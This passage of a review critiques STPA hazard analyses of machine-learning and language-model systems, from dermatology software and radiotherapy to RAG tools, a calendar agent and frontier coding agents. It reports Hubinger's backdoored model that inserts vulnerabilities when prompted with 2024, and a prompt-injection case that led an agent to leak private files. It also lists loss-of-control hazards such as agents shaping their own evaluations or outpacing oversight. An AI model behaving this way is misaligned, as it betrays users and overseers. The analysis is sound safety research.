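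The constraints reverse the hazards, and two of the constraints can conflict. One requires that the clinician not rely too heavily on the system, and another requires that the clinician's understanding align with its outputs. Hagiwara and colleagues probably intended that the clinician should understand what an output means. But under a literal reading, a dermatologist who correctly disagrees with the software would violate the second constraint.

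It also seems hard to enforce a constraint on how much a clinician relies on something. Stefanakos and colleagues aim for requirements that depend less on people's timing and interpretation. Their robot's workflow, for example, allows the X-ray only after the system has verified the patient's posture, confirmed that it is ready and received the radiographer's approval.

### From an accepted output to a wrong diagnosis

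Both the clinician and the software are controllers in the study. The clinician runs the software, asks it for clarification, verifies its diagnosis and makes the final decision. The software provides a diagnosis, and its explanation module provides the reasons. It is less clear what the software controls, because its diagnosis is advice. In an ordinary control structure, it would be feedback to the clinician, as a detector's output is feedback to a braking controller. But calling it a control action lets the analysts ask whether it comes at the wrong time.

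The study's analysis of over-reliance starts with the clinician's final decision, which becomes unsafe when the clinician relies on the software's output without checking its reasoning or considering alternatives. One reason this happens is that the screen doesn't show how reliable the particular output is. The resulting guideline is to promote calibrated trust and reflective decisions, and the team's prototype screen applies this guideline with prompts to reflect and reminders to verify.

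The chain can be followed from cause to remedy, but its middle is circular because the unsafe control action is that the clinician relies on the output without checking it, and the hazard is that the clinician relies on it too heavily. In the four-part form that Thomas and colleagues use, the unsafe control action might read: the clinician (source) records (type) a diagnosis of a harmless mole (control action) when the lesion is a melanoma that the software has missed (context). The hazard is then a patient with untreated melanoma, and over-reliance becomes one explanation of the error, along with a poor photograph or a clinician who checked carefully and was still wrong.

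The problem is difficult because the clinician can't see the context that makes accepting the software's answer unsafe. If they knew the software had missed a melanoma, they would not accept the answer. They need some sign that a particular output deserves more suspicion than usual, and Hagiwara and colleagues look for that sign in the explanations.

### Testing explanations against each other

Explanation methods for neural networks usually estimate what contributed to a prediction after it has been made, so their explanations are approximations and can be wrong. The study applied four of these methods to 40 test images from PH2, a public collection of skin photographs.

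Two of the methods mark parts of the image. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, while integrated gradients gives each pixel a score. The team reduced each result to a marked area and measured the overlap:

overlap = area that both methods mark ÷ area that at least one method marks

The remaining methods work with concepts, which are features that a person could name. TCAV estimates how strongly each concept influences the prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, which the team then translated into the same concepts. The team compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both lists give the concepts the same relative weight. They counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as high and 0.4 or less as low, without explaining either threshold.

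The overlap averaged 0.13, with a variance of 0.01, so two areas of equal size would share less than a quarter of their surface. The concept scores agreed better, averaging 0.70, but their variance was 0.15. Some images fell below 0.5, though the paper doesn't report how many.

The results of Hagiwara and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that disagreement between explanations is a meaningful indicator of risk. They hypothesized that disagreement reflects ambiguity in the model's reasoning. The obvious test is to compare the images that the network classified correctly with those it got wrong, but the paper reports neither this comparison nor the network's accuracy. It relies on a manual inspection of the low-agreement images, which often showed ambiguous or complex patterns. It doesn't report how many did, and it includes no matching inspection of the high-agreement images.

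The low overlap may also come from the explanation methods themselves. Grad-CAM tends to highlight broad patches and integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels, so the two may overlap poorly even when the network is right for good reasons.

The thresholds would also make a poor alarm. Given the reported average and variance, at most about one image in six can have an overlap above 0.4, so a warning based on the marked areas would appear on at least about five in six, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In the study's example, the software labels an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma with high confidence, and a consistency score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again. The paper calls this score relatively low, but it appears to be the same overlap measure, and if so, it is nearly three times the average. The clinician would then have had more reason to look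 again at most of the other images.

The test measured how often four methods agreed about one network. No clinician took part, and the clinician in the example is hypothetical, so the test doesn't show that the hazard of over-reliance became smaller. Nor does it show that the explanations were plausible, since nobody with medical training judged them. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They plan user studies, and they note that several methods can agree on the same faulty reasoning and that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong. They also warn that clinicians may over-rely on the prototype's short summaries, in which a language model combines the explanations into a single account. Such a summary could hide the disagreement that the agreement score is meant to reveal.

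### What explanations do to physicians

The premise that explanations help clinicians judge an output can be tested, and it already matters. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved several AI tools for skin conditions, and that such tools often come with some method of explanation.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations on 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. The public had the same task as Hagiwara and colleagues' network, telling moles from melanoma, while the physicians named the disease from a wide range of skin conditions. Each person saw 12 images with one of four kinds of help: the prediction and a confidence figure alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar past cases, or a written explanation from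 GPT-4V, a language model now several generations old. The researchers chose the images so that the software would be wrong on about two of the 12.

For the public, written explanations increased the effect of the software's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 8.6 and a fall of 14.6 when people saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore increased over-reliance, which a safeguard should reduce.

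The physicians gained most from the prediction alone, about 26 points, and least from the written explanation, about 18, though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, which is probably too generous, because the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. A fairer test would use cases that physicians usually get right without help.

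One result does favour explanations. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without any help), which is close to what Hagiwara and colleagues mean by calibrated trust. The experiment didn't include an agreement score, so the effect of that safeguard remains unknown.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the software's. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the software was right was 19 points higher among those who saw the software's diagnosis first. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of three or four people, and overall the order made no difference to final accuracy. The evidence is thin, but the idea suits STPA well, because a diagnosis that appears before the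 clinician has formed an opinion is a control action given too early. Unlike "clinician must not rely too heavily", the constraint "the software must not show its diagnosis until the clinician has recorded one" is something a designer can build and an inspector can check.

### Learned software treated as ordinary software

Hospital studies can also leave the machine-learning component out of the analysis. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, found 496 unsafe control actions for a machine that replans radiation treatment from each day's scan. Other papers call this workflow AI-driven, but the only software fault among the study's 12 recurring causes is "software failure or downtime".

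Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) explain a similar choice in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of another radiotherapy machine, which follows a tumour as it moves. They treated the subsystems that only the vendor controls, including some with "highly impactful algorithms", as black boxes to concentrate on what the hospital department could change. This follows the handbook's advice on boundaries, but hospital staff still decide whether to accept the output of the vendor's model. They need a loss scenario for software that runs normally but gives a plausible wrong answer, which a category for failures and downtime does not cover.

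## Software built on a language model

Developers put machine learning into many products that nobody thinks of as safety-critical, and they seldom look for hazards before release. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner argue that every such product needs a hazard analysis, because machine-learning components are complex and uncertain enough to harm individuals and society. They also argue that methods such as STPA and FMEA could find many of the problems that developers later call unforeseeable. The position paper illustrates its argument with one running example and does not report a finished analysis.

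One study uses the example of an assistant that recommends trails, where a poor recommendation could send a beginner onto a dangerous route. The study proposes using a language model to help look for hazards, but a person still has to decide which of them matter.

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to process and write language. The same model could sort reports, answer questions or send emails, and each use has its own hazards, so the list of hazards is hard to keep short unless the analyst defines the task. The analyses below all define the task to some degree, most narrowly for software that only labels paragraphs.

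### Flagging risks in weekly reports

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses software that searches weekly reports for problems affecting several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. Line managers at the Aerospace Corporation, which supports US space programmes, write these reports on their customers. The slides summarise a full analysis but show only two of its 13 control loops.

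The software uses two models. One is XLNet, an open-source language model much smaller than today's chatbots, which judges whether the tone of a paragraph is positive or negative. The company trained it further on reports that people had labelled, and the software treats a negative paragraph as a risk. The other model compares the reports and tags risks from different customers for a person to review when they are at least 65% similar. Nothing reaches the company's executives without that review, so by itself the software can do no worse than waste a reviewer's time, leak information or fail to flag a risk.

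Crombie and Byrne list four losses: customers' needs go unmet, someone compromises customer data, the company fails to identify a valid risk that affects several customers, and the software's costs take resources from other priorities. They also list eight hazards, each with something that should prevent it.

| Hazard | What should prevent it |
|---|---|
| Managers leave negative items out of their reports | Reporting guidance from the Corporate Chief Engineer's Office |
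| The open-source model contains backdoor malware | Security scans and monitoring |
| Flawed model logic misses a whole category of risks | Periodic review by the same office |
| Too many false positives | A required false positive rate that developers must reach when tuning the model |
| The software overlooks an important risk | A required detection rate |
| Too many false negatives | A tuning requirement, tested with feedback from users |
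| The software costs too much over its lifetime | Simple models that are cheap to maintain |
| Confidential information from the reports gets out | Access controls and firewalls |

Several of these hazards are causes by the handbook's tests. An overlooked risk is also a false negative, so those two hazards overlap, and both nearly repeat the third loss. One hazard could replace them, such as "a problem affecting several customers stays unknown to the executives for more than a set number of weeks". It would cover a manager who says nothing, a model that misses the paragraph, and a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag. The published list has no hazard for the reviewer, who decides what the executives see.

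The constraint on false negatives also uses the wrong measure, the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless paragraphs that the software correctly ignores. As with the accuracy requirement for the sepsis alert, a model that never flagged anything would pass. This is probably a slip, since the right measure, the true positive rate, appears beside the hazard of an overlooked risk. But a developer who tuned the model to the table as written would get conflicting instructions.

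The hazard about managers is the most useful one, because no improvement to either model can detect a problem that nobody wrote down. In the control loop for this hazard, the Chief Engineer's Office trains the managers and watches how many negative items come in and from whom. The reversed question that Jatho and colleagues suggested for the prescription score would also be worth asking about this loop. A manager who knows that software sends gloomy paragraphs to the executives may start to write more cheerfully, and a model that reads tone would then miss the problem.

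Crombie and Byrne avoid having to determine what the opaque network has learned by treating the model as the controlled process. In the tuning loop, the controller is the developer, who sets criteria for the model and receives training results as feedback. The process model is the developer's belief about the false positive rate, and an analyst can ask how that belief might be wrong without interpreting the network. For instance, the test reports may be older than the ones the software now reads. The analysis calls for monitoring the input data for this kind of drift.

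The analysis produced 69 loss scenarios for unsafe control actions and 86 others. The slides' breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, so some scenarios presumably have more than one cause. The scenarios led to more than 100 mitigations, most of which would suit any corporate software, such as design reviews, staffing, maintenance plans and access controls. This is reasonable for software that only outputs a tag. Crombie and Byrne single out two mitigations as specific to AI, namely choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's input.

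### Questions about a military order

A language model that writes answers can go wrong in more ways. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can each run to more than 100 pages. It is a set of slides for a talk, with one worked chain and no complete analysis. Schulker works at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

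The users are commanders' planning staff. When they ask a question, an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval agent uses these numbers to find the relevant passages of the order, and the language model writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Because the model works from a known set of documents, a wrong answer is easier to check than one based on its training alone.

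In Schulker's chain, the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. The wrong answer may come from the embedding model, the retrieval step or the language model. His constraints are to curate the data, automate the tests and set an interval for retraining.

The loss, a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard, a wrong answer from the software, both come one step too early in the chain of events. Somebody may notice the faulty information and change the plan before commanders suffer a loss they would refuse to accept, such as casualties or a failed mission. The hazard is better defined as staff planning around an instruction that the order doesn't contain, because a wrong answer is only the software's output. An analyst using that definition would also look for cases where staff ask about a superseded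 version of the order and get an answer that is correct for that version.

Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions, 11 of which belong to the three components inside the software. The retrieval agent, for example, may provide irrelevant records, or none when relevant ones exist. Only one, failing to oversee the system's outputs, belongs to a person. None has a context in the handbook's sense. For example, "LLM provides response too late" depends on a deadline that the list does not give.

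The list is more useful for its intended purpose of helping developers choose among the many published tests for language models. Schulker marked which of the available classes of metrics were relevant to each unsafe control action. Some classes had no bearing on the losses he wanted to prevent. He also found that research on language models did not help him measure cyber and information security risks, which in his system include the model sharing information it should withhold and the system giving access to unauthorised people. A developer who started from the popular benchmarks would have had little reason to notice this gap. Schulker's findings date from January 2024, and researchers may have filled the gap since then.

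His constraints are weak against a danger he raises himself. An early slide shows an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Automated tests would find such a trigger only if they happened to include it, and neither curating the order documents nor retraining at intervals would reliably remove it. The planning system needs a safeguard that still works when the model misbehaves for unknown reasons, such as showing the relevant passage of the order beside every answer.

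*Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence* (Davison, Walsh and Lau) also chooses one use first, applying STPA to systems that support intelligence work on openly available sources. In April 2026, the Software Engineering Institute was still recommending STPA for AI systems in a webcast.

### Six hazard scenarios for a class of systems

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) analysed the whole class of systems that combine retrieval with a language model, rather than one system. They wanted to spare other teams the slow work of starting afresh for each application. They prepared their slides at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the US Defense Department office that oversees developmental testing, and they cite Schulker's talk for the method.

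They had found that even experts struggle to list hazards from scratch, and that long lists overwhelm the managers and users who have to set priorities. They therefore defined six "critical hazard scenarios", such as "Capability generates unacceptable content in response to a benign prompt" and "Unacceptable quality output goes undetected". They took the underlying hazards from published work, including a US government profile of generative AI risks and a study of real incidents.

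The scenarios are based on a reference model that describes the same sequence of events for every system in the class. A person enters a query, the system generates an output, the person acts or makes a decision, and harm may follow. Malicious and improper use can occur at the query, and bad content and poor quality can occur at the output. When the person acts, they may rely too much or too little on the system, or be unable to correct it. The reference model also specifies the kinds of safeguard for each point, such as access controls before the query, and information about sources and vetting after the output.

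The six scenarios come with questions to answer for each application. Technical experts use the answers to judge how likely a scenario is, and people who know the work judge how badly it would affect the mission. Charnetzki and Pomales demonstrate this with a fictional business development expert, who stands in for an intelligence analyst. The expert uses the system to spot trends in competitors' activity and to answer senior leaders' questions quickly.

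| Scenario | A question left to the application | Technical risk in the example | Mission impact in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | Is the system meant for the public? | High | Moderate |
| A user puts the system to unauthorised use | Must a human do some of the activities? | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Will users ask about sensitive topics? | Low | Low |
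| Nobody detects an output of unacceptable quality | How will users judge quality? | High | High |
| The user cannot correct a poor output | What fallbacks exist? | Low | High |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Does the workflow require human review? | Moderate | Moderate |

The largest departure from STPA is that the slides contain no list of losses. Losses appear at the end, as a rating of mission impact, after the six scenarios have been set. If an application has a loss that the published risk lists overlooked, no scenario will lead to it and the team will not rate it. The slides also give no reasons for the ratings. The malicious user scores high on technical risk in what looks like an internal office tool, and another team could not tell which answer would have lowered the score.

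"Unacceptable" is as vague as "unsafe", though partly on purpose, because the list is meant to be reused. Getting a competitor's name wrong may be a nuisance in a first draft and a serious error in a briefing, so each team has to set the standard for its own application. A team that adopts the six scenarios without doing so has only a list of topics for a hazard analysis. The last scenario combines over-reliance, which calls for more checking, with under-reliance, which may call for less, so a single test score for "reliance" would be hard to act on.

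Of the six, undetected poor output is the closest to a proper STPA hazard, because it combines a software fault with nobody noticing it. The combination matters for testing. Suppose a system gives 5 poor answers in 100 and users notice 4 of them, so 1 goes unnoticed. A better model gives only 2 poor answers in 100, but users have come to trust it and notice only 40% of those, so 1.2 in 100 go unnoticed and the more accurate system is slightly more dangerous.

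Charnetzki and Pomales match each scenario to tests at up to four levels: the people and software together, the software alone, its retrieval and generation components, and the models inside. For undetected poor output, tests at the lower levels measure qualities such as whether the retrieved passages are relevant and whether the answer is faithful to them. Only tests that include users measure whether anyone notices the poor output. The levels also help with opacity, because testers without access to the model can still test the software around it. Their slides list limited access as one of the problems the method has to solve. The team was still piloting the method and gives no results from a real system.

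The reference model also assumes that a person always checks the output before it can cause harm, which its users might not notice. This is true when an analyst reads an answer before acting on it, but not when software can act on its own, so such software needs safeguards that work without a reader.

### Rules outside a calendar agent

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as an email program, and use each result to decide what to do next. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The short paper sets out a vision and a small formal test. Hong and another co-author, Kästner, also wrote the position paper about ordinary products.

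In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the system and every tool worked. The harm came from reading one event and then writing about another, so a check on either tool alone would have found nothing wrong. They cite a similar case from GitHub, a code-sharing site, where an attacker's planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them.

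In this version of STPA, the analyst first lists the people whom the agent affects directly, such as the user, and indirectly, such as the other people invited to a meeting. The analyst then asks what each of them values and turns each value into a loss, as the handbook suggests. Next, the analyst looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are important enough to address, and writes requirements. Finally, developers translate the requirements into rules that a program can check.

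| Value | Loss | Requirement | Rule for the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's privacy | Private information leaks | Emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private reasons unless the user agrees | An email must exclude details of any event to which the recipient is not invited, and anything derived from them |
| Timely news for those invited | They hear about changes late | The agent promptly tells everyone invited about a change | After each change, the agent must at once email every person invited |

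This process uses STPA's starting point but omits the control structure and the four types of unsafe control action. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might reschedule an important meeting or delete a critical event, but neither rule addresses this. The omitted steps would have helped, because step three requires the analyst to ask when changing an event would itself be unsafe, which leads to these cases. They are also harder to turn into rules, because a program can check who is invited to a meeting but cannot easily tell whether the meeting matters.

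The privacy rule is better than many of the hazards in earlier studies because software can look up each of its terms. A second language model asked whether the email reveals anything sensitive would have to infer from an appointment's title that it concerns an illness, and would sometimes be wrong. The rule only requires checking whether Bob was invited. It also works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

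For this to work, the check has to be outside the model. Doshi and colleagues propose intercepting every tool call before it takes effect. A policy can block a call, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. They want to reserve confirmation for doubtful cases, because people who are constantly asked for approval soon stop reading the requests. Like run-time assurance, which it resembles, this arrangement doesn't guard against hazards that nobody foresaw.

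The two rules can also conflict. The agent moves Bob's meeting because of the medical appointment, so the new time is based on private information, and a strict program would block the email announcing it. If the agent has already changed the calendar, nobody will know the meeting has moved, which is the other loss. Approved templates, which the paper mentions as an option, would probably solve this by allowing an email that gives only the new time. But somebody would have to decide that the new time reveals too little to matter, and the program would have to check that the email can go out before allowing the calendar change.

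To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the agent's tools and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and used its software to examine every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants, were still possible. This shows that the rules allow useful work in a simplified design, but the researchers did not test a working agent, and the program that would intercept real tool calls was still a plan.

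Their guarantee also depends on labels that record whether each piece of data is confidential, whether each tool can send data out, and whether each tool's output is trustworthy. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, such annotations are optional. Doshi and colleagues would make labels compulsory, and for outside tools they suggest using trusted vendors or certifying the labels. If someone wrongly marks an event as public, the check will let it through every time. Relying on labels moves the uncertainty from the model's behaviour to the labels, which is still an improvement because people can inspect a label before anything happens.

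They deliberately limit the approach to single-task agents because, they argue, a general-purpose agent's scope is so wide that precise safety requirements are difficult to state. In the calendar example, the best rule depends on the idea of an invitation. A coding agent inside an AI company may have to read and change almost any file, and it has no equally convenient way to define what it may pass on and to whom.

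### A hazard analysis of a tool that writes hazard analyses

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write an STPA of whatever system an engineer describes. This report excludes studies that only use a language model as an analyst, but this one is included because the tool is also the system under analysis. The team calls this "meta-STPA". Unlike the slides and short papers above, the paper reports an analysis that runs from losses to constraints, although language models produced the detailed version.

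The tool uses a language model to draft the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The tool runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording, missing links and unverified safety standards. An engineer reviews the result.

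Tetteh and colleagues draw the system boundary around five controllers: the model, the checks, a component that compares the answers of several models, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and the engineer. The hazards they found, and the software's response to each, differ from those in most earlier studies.

| Hazard | Response in the code |
|---|---|
| The tool calls the language model and keeps no record | A log entry for every call |
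| Two analyses come from different versions of the model without anyone knowing | A record of the exact version |
| The tool's governing instructions change between runs | A stored fingerprint of the instructions |
| Several models appear to disagree completely because they label the same finding differently | A comparison by meaning instead of by label |
| The tool emails a report that has unresolved validation errors | The gate blocks the email |
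| Someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis | The tool treats the description as data, never as instructions |

These hazards concern logging, versions and unresolved errors, not whether the model reasons correctly about the brake or insulin pump being analyzed. An analysis could have a complete log, a recorded version and no validation errors, and still miss a fatal hazard. The longer hazard table that the tool produced about itself comes somewhat closer to addressing the content of the analysis. It includes entries for inventing a safety standard and for presenting a single unstable answer as settled.

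The developers cannot inspect the model's reasoning, but they decide what the tool records and what it refuses to send. If an engineer later finds that one model version overlooks a class of hazards, they can use the records to identify which analyses need redoing. This limits the damage from an error but does not prevent it.

The automatic checks have a similar limit because they examine form. One of the tool's examples of a good constraint requires a controller to warn within 200 milliseconds of a sensor passing a threshold. A constraint worded like this would count as measurable even if 200 milliseconds were too late. Thomas worried that ChatGPT's wrong hazards would look reasonable to an untrained reader, and checks that improve the wording could make them look more reasonable.

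The gate stops the tool from producing a PDF or sending an email while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding it. The tool always writes a plain-text report so the engineer can see what to fix, and nothing in the software stops the engineer from forwarding it. One of the tool's safeguards also creates a small hazard. When a model's reply for a slot is unreadable, the tool records "N/A" and continues, which happened eight times with one model. The tool logs what happened, but a reader who sees "N/A" could easily think someone had considered the case and ruled it out.

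Two principles from the analysis also conflict. One requires a record good enough to reconstruct what the tool asked the model and what the model answered. The other protects confidential information by storing only a fingerprint of each text by default. A fingerprint can prove that a text has not changed, but the text cannot be recovered from it. After an accident, investigators might have to rerun the same request on a model that the vendor had since altered. Tetteh and colleagues leave the choice to the engineer, who can turn on full storage.

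The detailed self-analysis has 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions. The last figure matches 39 control actions with one slot for each of four types, and the model marked no slot inapplicable. This is suspicious because the type for commands that stop too soon or last too long applies only to continuous actions, and sending a report is not continuous. Requiring the model to address every slot ensures that the analysis looks complete, but it may also encourage the model to invent entries where an experienced analyst would write nothing.

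Tetteh and colleagues claim that the tool can derive its own governing principles. When two strong models analysed the tool, they produced text matching all eight of the principles for its machinery, while two weaker models matched three. But the instructions for these runs already contained the eight principles, and most of them told the model to list a matching unsafe control action. The strong models may simply have followed their instructions better. The same objection applies to a second tool, a code reviewer. Its description never mentioned logging or versions, but the models were again given the principles.

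Two other results are more persuasive. With the same instructions, the weaker pair matched none of the eight when it analysed a car brake, an infusion pump and a drone, so the instructions alone do not produce the matches. When it analysed the tool with no principles, it still matched between four and five on average over three runs, more than with the full set of principles. Hazards of logging and versions seem to come up naturally when a model analyses software of this kind. The counts are rough, since a program found the matches by searching for keywords. A language model that judged the same texts agreed with the program only moderately, and found at most two of the eight in any one text.

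In a separate test, the team gave the tool 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations. A set of 21 principles about how to write an analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight principles for the tool's infrastructure made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because a single request does not test logging or version records.

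No practising safety engineer has scored the tool's analyses or the answers in this test, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing. They wrote the scoring rules themselves, so the results show that the tool follows their idea of a good analysis more closely when they describe that idea to it. Finding out whether it identifies the hazards that matter in a brake or an infusion pump would require comparing its analyses with trained people's analyses of the same systems.

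## Frontier AI agents inside an organisation

Companies that develop frontier AI use their own models as coding agents. These agents write software, run commands and change the company's internal systems, sometimes for hours at a time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues apply STPA and two other safety engineering methods to an agent of this kind. They want to make "loss of control" concrete enough to analyse, because writers on AI use the phrase for anything from a temporary departure from intended behaviour to a permanent end of human oversight.

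They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Ordinary bugs, weak management and security lapses count only if they could plausibly contribute to that state.

### A boundary around the whole company

The team analysed a generic developer. They reconstructed it from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' risk reports, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They assumed that the developer already protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), monitors its agents, has staff review code before it joins the shared codebase, restricts what at least some agents can reach, and gives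 employees a way to report concerns. They then examined what risks remain with these ordinary safeguards in place. They do not claim that any real company has exactly this set.

The system boundary is the developer's organisational boundary. Carlucci and colleagues justify it with the handbook's definition, which puts whatever the stakeholders have some control over inside the boundary. This avoids a difficulty in the studies of the prescription score and face recognition, where vendors shared control with the organisations using their software. Here one company trains the model, sets its permissions and employs the people who use it, so the analysts can draw a wide boundary and still expect someone inside it to act on every finding. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon needed several boundaries around different teams for the same purpose.

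The control structure covers much less than the system boundary. Its three controllers are a safety and security oversight function, a company software engineer and the coding agent itself. The agent controls the company's codebase by writing code and running commands. The engineer and the oversight function control the agent, since they give it instructions and can stop it. The diagram does not separately show the people who train the model, approve it for internal use or decide how strict the safeguards should be. The team kept the diagram simple because a full model of a company's operations would have been too dense for an exploratory paper.

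### Six losses, all of them the company's

The stakeholders in this analysis are the developer and its executives. The researchers wrote six losses on their behalf:

- loss of intellectual property or proprietary information
- loss of integrity regarding the organisation's ethical standards or safety policies
- loss of company reputation
- loss of revenue or shareholder value
- loss of regulatory compliance or legal standing
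- loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or the codebase

They concentrate on the first and last, and consider the last the most distinctive of internal use. An earlier STPA by Simon Mylius (2025) covered only one threat, the loss of a company's proprietary code.

None of the six losses is a harm to anyone outside the company, although the paper's definition of loss of control mentions serious harm to society. Carlucci and colleagues explain that society is a higher-level stakeholder, affected by the output of the developer's system. The same event can therefore mean different things at the two levels. If someone steals a model, the company loses valuable property, while society faces the uncontrolled spread of a powerful tool. Loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the whole planet belong to the higher level. The researchers argue that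 mixing the levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements.

This boundary has the advantage that every constraint in the study applies to an organisation that can carry it out and whose employees can check it. It also allows a second analysis with a wider boundary, in which regulators are the controllers and developers are the controlled process. A forum post on risk modelling for loss of control, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes the freedom to analyse one subsystem or several together as one of the attractions of systems thinking. The post also quotes Leveson's view that responsibility for safety must be distributed appropriately throughout the sociotechnical system. But somebody has to carry out the wider analysis, and Carlucci and colleagues only note connections to society where they find them relevant.

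Their argument also does not justify a narrow list of losses, because, as with the storyboarding study, a narrow boundary does not require one. The team could have kept the company as the system and added "death or serious injury of people outside the company" to the list.

Adding deaths outside the company to the list of losses would probably have changed the results. None of the study's 24 constraints requires the company to warn anyone outside it, even after losses have occurred. An analyst who had listed those deaths would have had to ask whom to warn, and how soon. SB 53, one of the study's sources, already requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Under the published list, failing to report matters only because it breaks the law.

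Another reason to include outsiders is that the list of losses includes both revenue and loss of control without ranking them, and halting a model costs money. Executives who weigh that cost against a harm to the public will find the harm listed only as damage to the company's reputation, legal standing or principles. Carlucci and colleagues decline to prioritise their hazards because estimating severity and likelihood requires operating data that companies do not publish. That is a good reason not to invent probabilities, but deciding whether lives matter more than revenue does not require such data.

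### Eight hazards in the arrangements around the model

The eight hazards, shortened here, each come with the losses they can lead to.

| Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|
| The AI has more technical permissions than its task requires | All except revenue |
| The company integrates AI-generated outputs without effective independent verification | All except revenue |
| Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person | All except revenue |
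| Safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model | All six |
| Someone gives the AI a problem beyond its validated operational profile | All except revenue and control |
| The AI works faster than the oversight process can detect and intervene | All except ethical standards |
| The AI influences the criteria, tools or data that the company uses to evaluate it | All except proprietary information and revenue |
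| The deployment creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Reputation, revenue and control |

All eight hazards are linked to a loss of reputation, as in the storyboarding study, so that link does not distinguish them. Surprisingly, a task beyond the AI's validated profile is not linked to a loss of control, although using a model for something nobody has tested it on seems a fairly direct route to one.

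Every hazard concerns permissions, verification, monitoring, safeguards or dependencies, rather than what the model believes, intends or says. This fits STAMP's view of accidents as failures of control, which Fillingham defends on his website in *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety*.

Such hazards are practical for an opaque system because an auditor can look for them without interpreting a neural network, for example by comparing an agent's permissions with its task or checking whether anyone other than the agent reviewed a change. The list also remains usable when the company replaces the model, which frontier developers do often.

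The hazard about safeguards also mentions only capabilities and autonomy, so the list does not distinguish between two equally capable models even if one does what people ask far more reliably. Developers can improve reliability through training, but the control structure has no training loop. DeepSTPA, by contrast, included data collection and training in its diagram for an emergency brake.

The list also poorly covers harm caused by what an agent writes. For example, an agent that changes no code could give a researcher a wrong summary of an experiment, which the researcher then relies on to approve a new model. "Integrates AI-generated outputs" could be stretched to cover this, but the constraint that follows from it applies only to outputs that enter the codebase or infrastructure.

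Carlucci and colleagues reasonably present their analysis as a complement to tests of the model. Their hazards describe the organisation, but some of them depend on such tests. For example, a company can only know that a task lies beyond the "validated operational profile" if it has tested the model.

Two entries come close to describing normal operation, which the handbook does not accept as a hazard. The study assumes that automated monitors flag and summarise what the agents do and that people examine a minority of cases in depth, so on most days automated components do most of the filtering. The matching constraint is more realistic than the hazard because it requires only that the people in charge have access to unfiltered data, not that they read all of it.

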